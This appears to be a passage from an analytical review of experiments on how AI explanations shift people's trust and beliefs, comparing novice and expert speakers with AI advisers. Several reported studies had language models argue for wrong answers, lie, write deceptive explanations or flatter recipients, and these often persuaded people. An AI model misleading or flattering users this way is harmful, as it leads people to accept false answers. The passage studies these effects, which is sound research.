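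A better test would have novice and expert speakers give the same good explanation, the same poor one, or none, and compare how the odds of the claim change. Beforehand, other people would estimate how likely well-informed and ill-informed novices and experts are to give each explanation. If these estimates resembled those in the illustration, the probability model would predict that the poor explanation lowers the odds more for the expert's claim, and the scrutiny account that it lowers them more for the novice's. Adding an expert with a motive to lie would show whether doubts about honesty and doubts about knowledge have different effects.

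Researchers could also make some participants remember a long number while they read. If the novice gains more because readers examine his explanation more closely, this advantage should shrink when they are distracted. The probability models do not include effort, but they could. A distracted reader who cannot tell a good explanation from a poor one should give both a likelihood ratio close to 1. How accurately people judge an explanation would then depend on how closely they examine it, and Bayes' rule would determine how much that judgement should change their beliefs.

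## Whether the pattern holds when the source is an AI system

Participants in Tešić and Hahn's study could use a speaker's occupation to guess how much he knew. An AI system has no occupation, so people have to judge it by their general opinion of AI, how often it has been right before and what it writes.

The finding about novices and experts carries over to AI systems if an explanation adds more confidence when people have little trust in the system than when they have a lot. To test this, a study needs people at both levels of trust, and at each level some must see only the system's answer while others also see an explanation. Many studies of AI advice give everyone an explanation, so they can show whether trust increases the combined effect of the answer and explanation, but not how much the explanation adds.

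### Does it matter that the source is an AI system?

Research on people's general opinion of AI has produced mixed results. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) cites studies in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and others in which they judged an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In the paper's own experiments, an AI system argues against a conspiracy theory that the participant believes. These conversations often weaken the belief, possibly because people consider an AI system neutral and well informed, and so take its word.

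An experiment that Boissin and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 counts against this. Costello and colleagues report that the conversations in it reduced belief by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for reasoning questions. In one experiment, the adviser was either a language model or another participant, and recipients were not told which. Of those with an AI adviser, 94% recognised it as one, but those with a human adviser could only guess, and 53% of them thought it was an AI system. These recipients changed their answers about as often (51%) as those who correctly thought their adviser was human (47%).

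All of these people heard arguments, so the results measure the total effect of the label and the arguments together. Without arguments, people might still believe an assertion more if it were labelled as coming from a human expert rather than an AI system. If the same arguments then made both sources equally convincing, the arguments would have added more for the AI system, just as an explanation added more for Tešić and Hahn's novices. The results are compatible with this, but also with the label making no difference.

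Telling people about the system's motives had little effect either. In their first study, Costello and colleagues warned 132 participants that the AI system would try to change their minds. Their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10.9 points among 333 people who received no warning. Chance could easily produce this difference, but the study was too small to reliably detect differences below about 6 or 7 points. A warning that the system might lie could also have had a larger effect.

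### A record of right and wrong answers

People can also learn about a system by watching it succeed or fail. Jones and colleagues first asked psychology students to answer 30 questions with two possible answers each and rate their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the boat into the water (it goes down).

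Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students answered again and then learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

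In the first experiment, with 123 students, 95% switched when the adviser had always been right, 80% when it had been right half of the time and 61% when it had always been wrong. The rates are high partly because the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The adviser's record mattered, as the speaker's occupation did for Tešić and Hahn's readers. But every student had full conversations, so these are total effects, which don't show how much the adviser's arguments added to its bare answer.

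The students also rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in real life, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.1 for the adviser that was always right, 3.9 for the one that was right half the time and 2.5 for the one that was always wrong. They rated honest error (5.7) and an instruction to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations for the always-wrong adviser's answers, so they doubted its honesty as well as its competence.

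The adviser's record no longer mattered when students had to judge it for themselves. In the second experiment, 128 other students had the same kind of conversations without ever learning the correct answers. On the final question, 90% switched if the adviser had always been right, 88% if it had been right half of the time and 89% if it had always been wrong. The students had some idea of the difference, estimating that the adviser that was always right had said incorrect things less often than the others, but they switched about as often whichever adviser they had.

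A third experiment makes this more puzzling. Of the students who received no feedback and had disagreed with the adviser in the early conversations, 81% accepted its answer when it argued for the truth, but only 48% did when it argued for a falsehood. When the adviser gave its answer without arguments, the figures were 25% and 32%, so the arguments apparently helped students recognise the truth. Yet students who had resisted several false arguments were no less willing to follow the same adviser at the end. Tešić and Hahn found that a good explanation improves people's opinion of a speaker, but this result suggests that an unconvincing one may do little harm to their opinion of an AI system.

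### Bare answers and full conversations

The third experiment comes closest to testing the novice and expert pattern with an AI source, because it varied both the adviser's record and how much the adviser said. Jones and colleagues assigned 420 students to eight groups. Four groups had conversations with the adviser, and the other four saw only a message that named an answer as correct. Within each set of four, the adviser was either right or wrong about all of the first four questions, and students either learned the correct answers or did not.

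This time, the final question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of students who switched to that answer.

| Feedback | Adviser's record | Bare answer | Conversation | Gain from conversation | Odds of switching multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 25% | 67% | 42 points | 6.1 |
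| Yes | Always wrong | 6% | 21% | 15 points | 4.2 |
| No | Always right | 19% | 38% | 19 points | 2.6 |
| No | Always wrong | 16% | 48% | 32 points | 4.8 |

When students knew the adviser's record, conversation added more for the adviser that had always been right, the opposite of what Tešić and Hahn found for explanations from novices and experts. Without feedback, conversation added more for the adviser that had always been wrong. This hardly supports their finding, because students in these groups had no reliable way to know which adviser they had and followed the bare answers of both about equally often.

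Neither difference was statistically significant (p = .57 with feedback and p = .44 without), but the experiment was too small to estimate either one precisely. With feedback, conversation multiplied the odds of switching by an estimated 1.6 times as much for the adviser that had always been right. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for this ratio from about 0.3 to 8, so the true difference could be large in either direction.

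Measuring the effect in percentage points also exaggerates the contrast. Few students accepted a bare answer from an adviser that had always been wrong, so a conversation that multiplied the odds of switching by four added only 15 points. The scale makes the gain look larger for the more trusted adviser here, because acceptance of its bare answer started closer to 50%. In Tešić and Hahn's experiments, it made the gain look larger for the less trusted speaker.

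Jones and colleagues also measured how far students' confidence moved towards the adviser's answer. With feedback, it moved by about 27 points after a bare answer and 61 after a conversation if the adviser had always been right, and by 9 and 24 points if the adviser had always been wrong. Conversation therefore added about 34 points for the reliable adviser and 15 for the unreliable one, a difference that was just significant (p = .049). Since the students began with only about 2.5% confidence in the adviser's answer, the averages imply that conversation multiplied the odds by roughly 4 for the reliable adviser and 3 for the unreliable one. The difference is again smaller in odds than in points. The evidence from this test is weak, because the p value is so close to .05 and the researchers had planned to test switching, not confidence.

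The conversations also contained much more than explanations, since students could raise objections and ask questions, and the adviser could flatter them. The source was described differently too. Students who received bare answers read that these were hints from "an experimental AI assistant", while those who had conversations expected "an advisor". The word "experimental" might make people more cautious, so some of the apparent gain from conversation may come from the description. The different descriptions could explain why conversation helped both advisers, but not why it helped one more than the other.

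The results for bare answers also cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that trust in AI systems starts high and falls only when people see mistakes. They base this on conversations, in which the adviser was very persuasive from the start. In the groups with feedback, when students and the adviser disagreed on the first question, 74% of students accepted a true answer and 61% a false one after a conversation, but only 32% and 29% did after a bare answer. So before students had seen any record, most did not accept the AI system's word alone over a confident answer of their own. Much of what looks like initial trust in the adviser may be the effect of its arguments.

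### When a source has explained its mistakes well

If conversation really adds more for an adviser with a good record, the reason may be that people can see from a record of mistakes how well the adviser defends false answers, which they can't see from a humble occupation. A student's good explanation suggests that he knows the subject, because an ignorant student would probably have struggled to give it. But someone who has heard an AI system fluently explain four answers, and then learned that they were false, has seen that it can argue for a falsehood about as well as for the truth, so another good explanation from it should hardly change her mind.

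The same would apply if she suspected the system of lying, as many of the students did, because a liar can pick a falsehood that is easy to explain. Tešić and Hahn's novices had no record of well-explained mistakes and no motive to deceive, so the result might hold for an AI system that people consider poorly informed, but not for one they have caught giving convincing reasons for wrong answers.

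The adviser that was wrong all four times also comes close to the missing test of a speaker nobody trusts. If explanations worked only by making their source seem more reliable, they should add almost nothing for such an adviser. Yet conversation raised the rate of switching from 6% to 21%, which suggests that some students judged the arguments for themselves, even though the arguments were wrong. But with about 50 students in each group, these are roughly 3 and 11 people, and even the 21% was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

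Jones and colleagues found clearer evidence in a fourth experiment, which compared AI advisers with human ones. The human advisers were other participants, who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them. The AI adviser was now GPT-5. On earlier questions, advisers had been right either every time or half of the time, and all recipients had learned the correct answers as they went. On the final question, the AI adviser persuaded 90% of recipients if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half of the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively.

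A good record helped the AI system far more than it helped people (p = .002). The AI system's advantage over a human adviser was 39 percentage points when both had always been right and 10 points when both had been right half of the time. These differences correspond to multiplying the odds of switching by 8.6 and 1.5, respectively, so the interaction is not an artifact of the percentage scale.

The AI system probably had an advantage partly because it explained its answers better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. When arguing for the correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations and the AI system in 5%. One human adviser told a recipient that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. The paper suggests that such explanations may have cancelled out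 the credit human advisers earned by being right.

If explanations account for most of the difference between AI and human advisers, better explanations added more for a source with a good record than for one with a mixed record. That would again be the reverse of the pattern for novices and experts. It would fit the account based on well-explained mistakes, because the AI adviser with a mixed record had argued well for two wrong answers. But the experiment compared better explanations with worse ones, not with bare answers, and AI systems differ from people in more than how well they explain. For example, Jones and colleagues point out that recipients may expect an AI system to behave more consistently than a person, and so give more weight to its record.

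### Explanations with and without cited references

In most everyday use, nobody tells people whether the AI system was right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations under these conditions, but varied whether answers cited references instead of varying the system's record. In the study, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system described as similar to ChatGPT.

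Half of Theta's answers were correct. Half came with an explanation and half with three clickable references, in all combinations. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, each a paragraph, in 2024. The one for Brazil gives the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 440 million. These figures are also evidence for the answer, so a reader who accepts them can work it out herself. After seeing Theta's answer, participants gave their own and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

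| Theta's answer | Cited references | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation | Gain | Agreement without explanation | Agreement with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | 4.55 | 5.26 | 0.71 | 67.2% | 78.2% | 11.0 points |
| Correct | Yes | 5.50 | 5.83 | 0.33 | 73.4% | 79.9% | 6.5 points |
| Incorrect | No | 4.92 | 5.47 | 0.55 | 78.2% | 82.8% | 4.6 points |
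| Incorrect | Yes | 5.43 | 5.61 | 0.18 | 68.2% | 76.9% | 8.7 points |

An explanation raised confidence less when Theta also cited references. Kim and colleagues found this interaction significant (p = .004), with no sign that it differed between correct and incorrect answers. At first sight, it resembles the result for novices and experts, with cited references in place of expertise. Some participants said references made Theta's answers more credible, and 29 said they had given a different answer from Theta's when it cited none. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a reference, so most people can only have treated the references as a sign of credibility.

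The resemblance is weaker than it looks because participants rated their confidence in their own answers, not in Theta's, and between a sixth and a third of them disagreed with Theta, depending on the kind of response.

Agreement with Theta better indicates whether participants believed its claim, and it shows no such interaction. Averaged over correct and incorrect answers, an explanation raised agreement by 7.8 points without references and by 7.6 with them. References reduced the gain when Theta was correct but increased it when Theta was incorrect. Explanations and references may therefore have given people overlapping reasons to feel sure of their answers, while an explanation increased agreement with Theta about as much with references as without them.

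The confidence scale may also have produced part of the interaction. Participants who saw references were already at about 5.5 out of 7, which left less room for an explanation to raise their confidence. When Theta was correct, an explanation closed 29% of the remaining distance to 7 without references and 22% with them. When Theta was wrong, the figures were 26% and 11%, respectively. By this rough measure, the limited room accounts for much of the difference when Theta was correct, but less of it when Theta was wrong.

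References also differ from expertise in that they belong to a particular answer rather than to the speaker. All eight answers came from Theta, and the researchers did not ask participants after each one how reliable they thought Theta was. Participants might have thought an answer with references was more likely to be right without trusting Theta any more than before. An experiment closer to Tešić and Hahn's would describe Theta as highly accurate to some participants and as often wrong to others.

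How participants interpret the explanations may matter too. Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and interviewed them. Nine treated its reasons as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answer. A person who believes this can take sensible reasons as a sign that the system works properly, and trust it more. But language models can give sensible reasons for an answer they reached in some other way, so this inference is less reliable than it would be for a colleague describing her own thinking. Several participants with technical knowledge of language models rejected the inference.

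Three of Theta's twelve explanations for incorrect answers contradicted themselves, which gave people a reason to trust it less. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by figures that put the share at about half. Participants agreed with the incorrect answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent. With no explanation, average agreement was about 73%. Contradictory explanations therefore did not raise agreement as consistent ones did, and may have lowered it slightly. The researchers found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text and did not assign them at random, so the three questions may differ from the others in other ways.

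In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence*, explanations made no detectable difference to people's confidence in their own answers. This does not necessarily contradict the Theta results, because people in the fact-checking study were about as confident as the participants who saw Theta's references. For those participants, an explanation added only 0.2 to 0.3 points, a gain that could easily go undetected.

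### Trust in AI and the total effect of its arguments

People who trust AI more also respond more strongly to its arguments against conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A language model summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system. In the second study, confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9 among people who discussed the theory with the system. It fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed something else, such as cats and dogs.

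Before the conversation, participants had rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. The researchers combined this study with two earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 people. Each additional point of trust was associated with a 2.1-point larger reduction in belief, relative to people who had talked about something else. The effect would therefore be about 13 points larger for someone who answered 7 than for someone who answered 1. The conversations still reduced belief by an estimated 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

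This is consistent with Tešić and Hahn's finding because it concerns the total effect of the conversation. The comparison group heard nothing about the conspiracy theory, not even an assertion that it was false. In a hypothetical example, the bare assertion might reduce belief by 2 points among people who distrust AI and by 8 points among people who trust it. If the arguments then reduced belief by a further 9 and 6 points respectively, the totals would be 11 and 14. Trust would make the whole conversation more effective even though the arguments added less. Similarly, in Experiment 5, people were most confident in a claim when an expert explained it, although the explanation increased confidence more when the source was a novice.

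The researchers also did not assign participants' levels of trust, and people who like new technology may respond differently from others to arguments of any kind. Random assignment to conversations shows that the conversations caused the average fall in belief, but not that trust caused the differences between people.

One group in the first study did hear something close to a bare assertion. The AI system told these 129 people that their theory was false, but had instructions not to use evidence or reasoning. Their belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary conversations, so evidence and reasoning added about 7 points, roughly two thirds of the total effect. That figure may slightly understate what the arguments added, because the system instead used stories, analogies and appeals to people's feelings, such as asking them to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks.

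These results also suggest how much a conversation adds to an explanation. When Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single written message that answered the participant's reasons, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. The change in belief was strongly related to the AI system's use of facts and evidence, but had no detectable relationship with how much the system tried to build rapport. If the same is true of the reasoning questions in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, most of the gain from conversation there came from the content of the arguments.

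The reasoning questions may be different, however. Across all four of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers that flattered the recipient were more likely to succeed, even after controlling for other features of the conversation. Advisers that used mathematics or appealed to general principles were no more likely to succeed. Neither team assigned flattery or rapport at random, so advisers may have complimented recipients who were already persuaded. Flattery in the adviser's first message also predicted success, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

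Researchers could use the conspiracy study to test more directly whether arguments add more when trust is low, because the first study also measured trust in AI. They could compare ordinary conversations with the ones that avoided evidence and reasoning, separately for people with low and high trust. If the pattern for novices and experts holds, the 7-point difference should be larger among people who distrust AI. Costello and colleagues do not report this comparison, and with 333 people in one group and 129 in the other, it could detect only a very large interaction.

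## Wrong answers, and when to show an explanation

Tešić and Hahn did not score their claims as true or false, so they could not tell whether the confidence readers gained from an explanation was deserved. Developers can often check what share of an AI system's answers are right. That share is the system's *actual reliability*, which can be higher or lower than its perceived reliability.

| | People think the source is unreliable | People think the source is reliable |
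|---|---|---|
| The source is usually right | Unjustified distrust: people reject many correct answers, and an explanation could persuade them to accept more | Justified trust: people already accept most answers, so an explanation has little to add |
| The source is usually wrong | Justified distrust: people reject most wrong answers, and an explanation could persuade them to accept some | Unjustified trust: people accept many wrong answers, and an explanation could add to them |

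If explanations raise confidence most when people consider the source unreliable, as they did for Tešić and Hahn's novices, their largest effects are in the left-hand column. Those effects can help or harm, depending on how often the source is right.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Suppose explanations persuade people to accept 15 more of every 100 answers, and are equally persuasive whether the answer is right or wrong. If the AI system is right 70% of the time, people accept 10.5 more right answers and 4.5 more wrong ones. If it is right 40% of the time, they accept 6 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. The explanations therefore help users of the first system and harm users of the second.

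The costs of the two kinds of acceptance matter too. If p is the system's accuracy, the explanation does more good than harm when

p / (1 − p) > harm from accepting a wrong answer / benefit from accepting a right one

If the harm and the benefit are equal, p only has to exceed 50%. If accepting a wrong diagnosis does three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, p has to exceed 75%, so the system that is right 70% of the time should not explain itself in this way.

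Even this may be too optimistic. People who know something about a subject reject wrong answers more often than right ones, so the system is usually right less often about the answers they reject than it is overall. If an explanation persuades people to accept a fixed share of the answers they would have rejected, whether it helps depends on this lower accuracy.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues found a result close to the invented case when 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was incorrect. By these figures, explanations improve average accuracy if the advice is right more than about 52% of the time. If the advice were right 70% of the time, the average improvement would be only 1.6 points.

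People without medical training may be more vulnerable. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes a study in which explanations written by a language model improved lay participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI diagnosis was correct. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. Explanations in Kim and colleagues' study also increased agreement with Theta's answers, whether correct or incorrect.

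### Explanations for wrong labels

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how a language model's explanation of a wrong answer affects people's beliefs. In their main experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw explanations.

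GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations by completing "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it defends a wrong label. The table shows the average ratings that their published regression implies.

| Headline | AI label | Rating with label only | Rating with explanation | Shift towards the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
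| False | Correct | 1.68 | 1.61 | 0.07 |
| False | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 | 0.25 |
| True | Correct | 3.62 | 3.77 | 0.15 |
| True | Wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 | 0.25 |

Compared with a correct label, a wrong label alone raised the average rating of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered that of true headlines by about 1 point. Adding an explanation moved ratings another quarter of a point in the wrong direction. With wrong labels alone, people still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but with explanations added, they believed the false ones more.

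Danry and colleagues quote 1.72 points for the wrong label and 0.72 for the explanation as the effects for true headlines, but these numbers are interaction terms, which measure how much the effects differ between true and false headlines. The table gives the effects themselves, which are smaller.

Explanations in this experiment strengthened the effect of wrong labels more than that of correct ones, whereas Graeber and colleagues found that explanations helped true answers spread more than false ones. Part of the reason may be that human speakers who were right tended to give better explanations. GPT-3's explanations were not worse when it argued for a falsehood, and the researchers selected its explanations for quality. Correct labels also had less room to change ratings, particularly on false headlines, where the average rating was already 1.68 on a scale that starts at 1.

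The effect did not clearly extend to trivia. When another 610 people rated trivia statements in the same way, wrong labels changed their ratings even more than in the headline experiment, but explanations had no significant additional effect. People may have deferred to the AI system on trivia so readily that explanations could add little.

The paper's title compares deceptive explanations with honest ones. Participants who read explanations changed their headline ratings by an average of 0.39 points when the explanation was honest and 0.68 when it was deceptive. This doesn't necessarily mean that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, because people's first ratings are on average closer to the truth than to the opposite, which leaves more room for wrong advice to move them. Someone who rates a true headline 4, for example, can raise the rating by only 1 point after an honest explanation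 but can lower it by 3 after a deceptive one. The comparison with bare labels avoids this problem because the label and the direction in which it pushes people are the same with and without the explanation.

#### Logic, trust and knowledge

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the label would have to be correct. Others would not have supported the label even if true. On false headlines, deceptive explanations raised belief by about 0.35 points less when they were invalid (p = .02). Readers apparently noticed some of the gaps in the logic, much as Theta's users were less persuaded by explanations that contradicted themselves. Validity made no significant difference on true headlines or on trivia.

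This justifies only modest optimism. Each headline had one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines, which may have differed in other ways. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the text describes an analysis of only the ratings with explanations, but the published analysis lists all 11,780 ratings. Checking an explanation's logic doesn't protect against a false premise, since a reader who accepts an invented statistic can reason validly from it to a false conclusion.

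After the task, participants answered six questions about how much they trusted the AI system. Those with more trust were more easily misled by labels without explanations. A wrong label's effect on ratings of false headlines was 0.35 points larger for each additional standard deviation of trust. But adding an explanation had about the same further effect at every level of trust (interaction −0.01, standard error 0.09).

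If Tešić and Hahn's pattern applied here, the explanation should have had a larger effect on people with little trust. The experiment showed no sign of this, but it is not strong evidence against it. The standard error was 0.09, so the effect could have been nearly 0.2 points larger for each standard deviation decrease in trust, which is substantial compared with the average effect of 0.25. Participants also rated their trust only at the end, after the explanations may already have changed it.

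The more knowledgeable people said they were about a false headline, the more a deceptive explanation increased their belief in it. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains this. But participants rated their knowledge after the AI system had given its feedback, so believing the explanation could have made them feel that they understood the topic.

### Confidence, accuracy and checking

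An explanation can also make people more confident without improving their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which 27 master's students worked out the missing panel in visual puzzles, with an AI prediction shown first and an explanation afterwards. They answered 37.0% correctly without help, 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. When the prediction was wrong, about a third of their answers were correct both before and after the explanation, so it did not help them spot the error.

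Everyone in this experiment saw the explanation at the last step, so there was no comparison group that looked at the puzzle a third time without it. Some of the extra confidence might therefore come from spending more time on the answer. The rise was also small, 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

The result was very different for verbal reasoning. In another of the paper's experiments, 80 students answered ten difficult questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. The researchers chose questions on which six of ChatGPT-5's predictions were right and four were wrong. One group of 20 students saw only the predictions, and another 20 also saw the model's explanations.

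| Measure | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct prediction | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Found the correct answer despite a wrong prediction | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Correct answers overall | 48.5% | 72.5% |

With this explanation, students accepted more correct predictions and corrected more wrong ones, so an explanation like this would be worth showing however accurate the system is. They also did better than ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of the questions, but they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

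The contrast is most likely due to how easily people can check the explanations. An LSAT question contains the argument to be judged, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with the text. To check a verbal explanation of a visual pattern, she first has to translate the words into shapes. An explanation of a news headline may rest on facts that she cannot check. However, the puzzle and LSAT experiments also used different AI models and participants, so ease of checking is not the only possible cause.

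The format of the support may matter as well as the subject. In a third experiment, with 20 people per group, puzzle-solvers who saw a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of wrong predictions, compared with 37.5% among those who saw the probability the model gave to each possible answer. The four kinds of AI support tested did not differ significantly on this measure (p = .055), but the result fits the idea that people can miss uncertainty when they read a fluent explanation that they would notice if they saw the probabilities.

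### Showing explanations only when trust is low

If explanations can both help and harm, a system could show them only when people seem likely to reject good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a system that adapted to its users' trust. Laypeople with a degree answered two-choice science questions, such as whether water dissolves salts well because of its strong polarity or its low pH. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

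Each person worked through 30 problems. They first answered alone, then saw the AI system's prediction and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. The system was a simulation that drew its answers at random and was right 71% of the time. A second version for the science questions overstated its confidence and was right 64% of the time.

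Without explanations, people's latest trust rating predicted how they treated the next piece of advice. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower.

In the adaptive condition, people saw a supporting explanation only when their last trust rating was 4 or lower. The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations and was instructed to argue convincingly for the predicted answer even if it was wrong. When trust was this low, under-reliance was 13 to 31% lower than among people who never saw explanations, and final answers were 10 to 19% more accurate.

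Srinivasan and Thomason do not specify whether these percentages are relative changes or percentage points. A 31% relative reduction from 68% would leave under-reliance at 47%, while a reduction of 31 points would leave it at 37%. They are probably percentage points. In the science task, the reductions of 31 in under-reliance and 7 in over-reliance add up to 38, the largest reduction in inappropriate reliance reported in the abstract. Relative reductions in two different rates would not add up like this.

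The accuracy figures are also consistent. These laypeople were right 67% of the time without help, so an assistant with 71% accuracy should be right in about 55% of their disagreements. For the overconfident assistant, the share is about 47%. If the assistant is right in half of the disagreements, falls of 31 and 7 points would make final answers in those cases 19 points more accurate, the top of the reported range.

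If over-reliance fell too, the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making all advice more persuasive, as in the invented example. This happened even though GPT-4o was supposed to defend both right and wrong answers. It may be hard to convince someone with a degree that water dissolves salts because of its low pH.

However, few of the decisions were relevant. Twenty doctors made 600 decisions, but a doctor can under-rely on the assistant only when the doctor's first answer is wrong and the assistant's is right. Given the doctors' unaided accuracy of 74%, this should happen about 110 times, and trust was low in only some of those cases. When the researchers calculated reliance separately for each person and left out people with fewer than three relevant decisions, most conditions had fewer than ten people left at low or high trust.

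#### Arguments against the system's own answer

When a user's last trust rating was 9 or 10, Srinivasan and Thomason instead had the system give a reason why its prediction might be wrong. For a seven-year-old with a fever and a hoarse voice, the system kept its diagnosis of laryngitis but added that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23% and increased accuracy by 8 to 20%. These figures are also probably percentage points.

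Showing a counter-explanation every time worked less well. With the overconfident assistant, people with high trust did worse than people who never saw a counter-explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear. A doctor who sees a reservation after every diagnosis, for example, may start to skim it.

The researchers then repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. The model generated ten lines of reasoning for each question, and its most common answer became its final answer. When trust was low, people saw one of the arguments for that answer. When trust was high, they saw an argument for the other answer if the model had produced one.

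| Measure | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct answers at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The results resemble those with the simulated assistant, so they are less likely to be a product of the simulation. But this test had only two groups of 30 people, and neither saw explanations on every question. It therefore supports showing people explanations, but does not show that timing them according to people's trust works better than always showing them. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, and a more capable one might produce more convincing explanations for its wrong answers.

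#### Detecting trust

Participants rated their trust in the system after every problem, which few people would tolerate in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to infer trust from information such as the assistant's recent accuracy and how much more often it had been right than the user. They tested five methods on 900 interactions, and the estimates correlated only moderately with the reported ratings (0.25 to 0.51).

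The methods were especially poor at finding the moments when the system should intervene. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either low or high trust. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed cases and false alarms. A detector that scores 0.5 and makes both errors equally often misses half of the real cases, and half of its alarms are false.

Asking people directly how much they trust the assistant may be the better option. In a separate check, people who rated their trust after each problem relied on the assistant about as much as people who did not, so the question apparently did little to change their behaviour. A system could ask only occasionally, but it would then miss sudden changes in trust.

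### Does low trust make explanations more effective?

The adaptive condition showed supporting explanations only when trust was low, so their benefit there can't be compared with their benefit at higher trust. Explanations might have increased acceptance of correct answers just as much among people with more trust. Their success at low trust therefore resembles Tešić and Hahn's finding but does not establish that it holds in a practical setting.

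More room for improvement when trust is low is not a good reason to assume that explanations help more there. Doctors accepted 32% of correct diagnoses that conflicted with their own when trust was low, and 60% at other times. An explanation that doubled the odds of acceptance in both cases would raise these figures to about 48% and 75%, gains of 16 and 15 points. Since an equally strong explanation would produce almost equal gains in this range, a large difference in gains, if someone measured it, would suggest that the explanation's effect depends on trust.

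Srinivasan and Thomason also did not assign trust at random. A rating of 4 may come from someone sceptical of AI in general or someone who has just watched the assistant make two mistakes. Such people may differ from others in knowledge or in how carefully they read. The explanations may also have changed later trust ratings. If they restored trust among the people who were easiest to persuade, the remaining low ratings would come from people who were harder to persuade than those who gave low ratings in the comparison group.

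The explanation also came with a 15-second wait, which might have led people to reconsider their answer whatever the explanation contained. The researchers tested pauses without explanations in one of the science settings. At low trust, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did little to improve reliance, which counts against this possibility. But the message appeared before people saw the prediction, when they had nothing to reconsider. A 10-second pause with the prediction on screen did reduce over-reliance, though the researchers tried it only at high trust. Testing that pause at low trust would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the wait, but nobody has done so.

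A direct test would assign people to start with either an accurate or an inaccurate assistant, then give both groups the same answers, half of them with explanations. Everyone would wait equally long. The answers would have to include both right and wrong ones, so researchers could measure how an explanation changes acceptance of each.

### Correcting distrust and removing it

The first reason to show explanations when trust is low is that distrust leads people to reject correct answers. A doctor who rejects two thirds of the correct diagnoses that conflict with her own loses most of the help the system could give her. Much of this distrust also has little basis. The simulated assistant's mistakes were random, so an assistant with 71% accuracy would give two wrong answers in a row two or three times in 30 problems. A user who loses faith after such a run is more likely to reject the next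 answer, although it is as likely to be right as any other.

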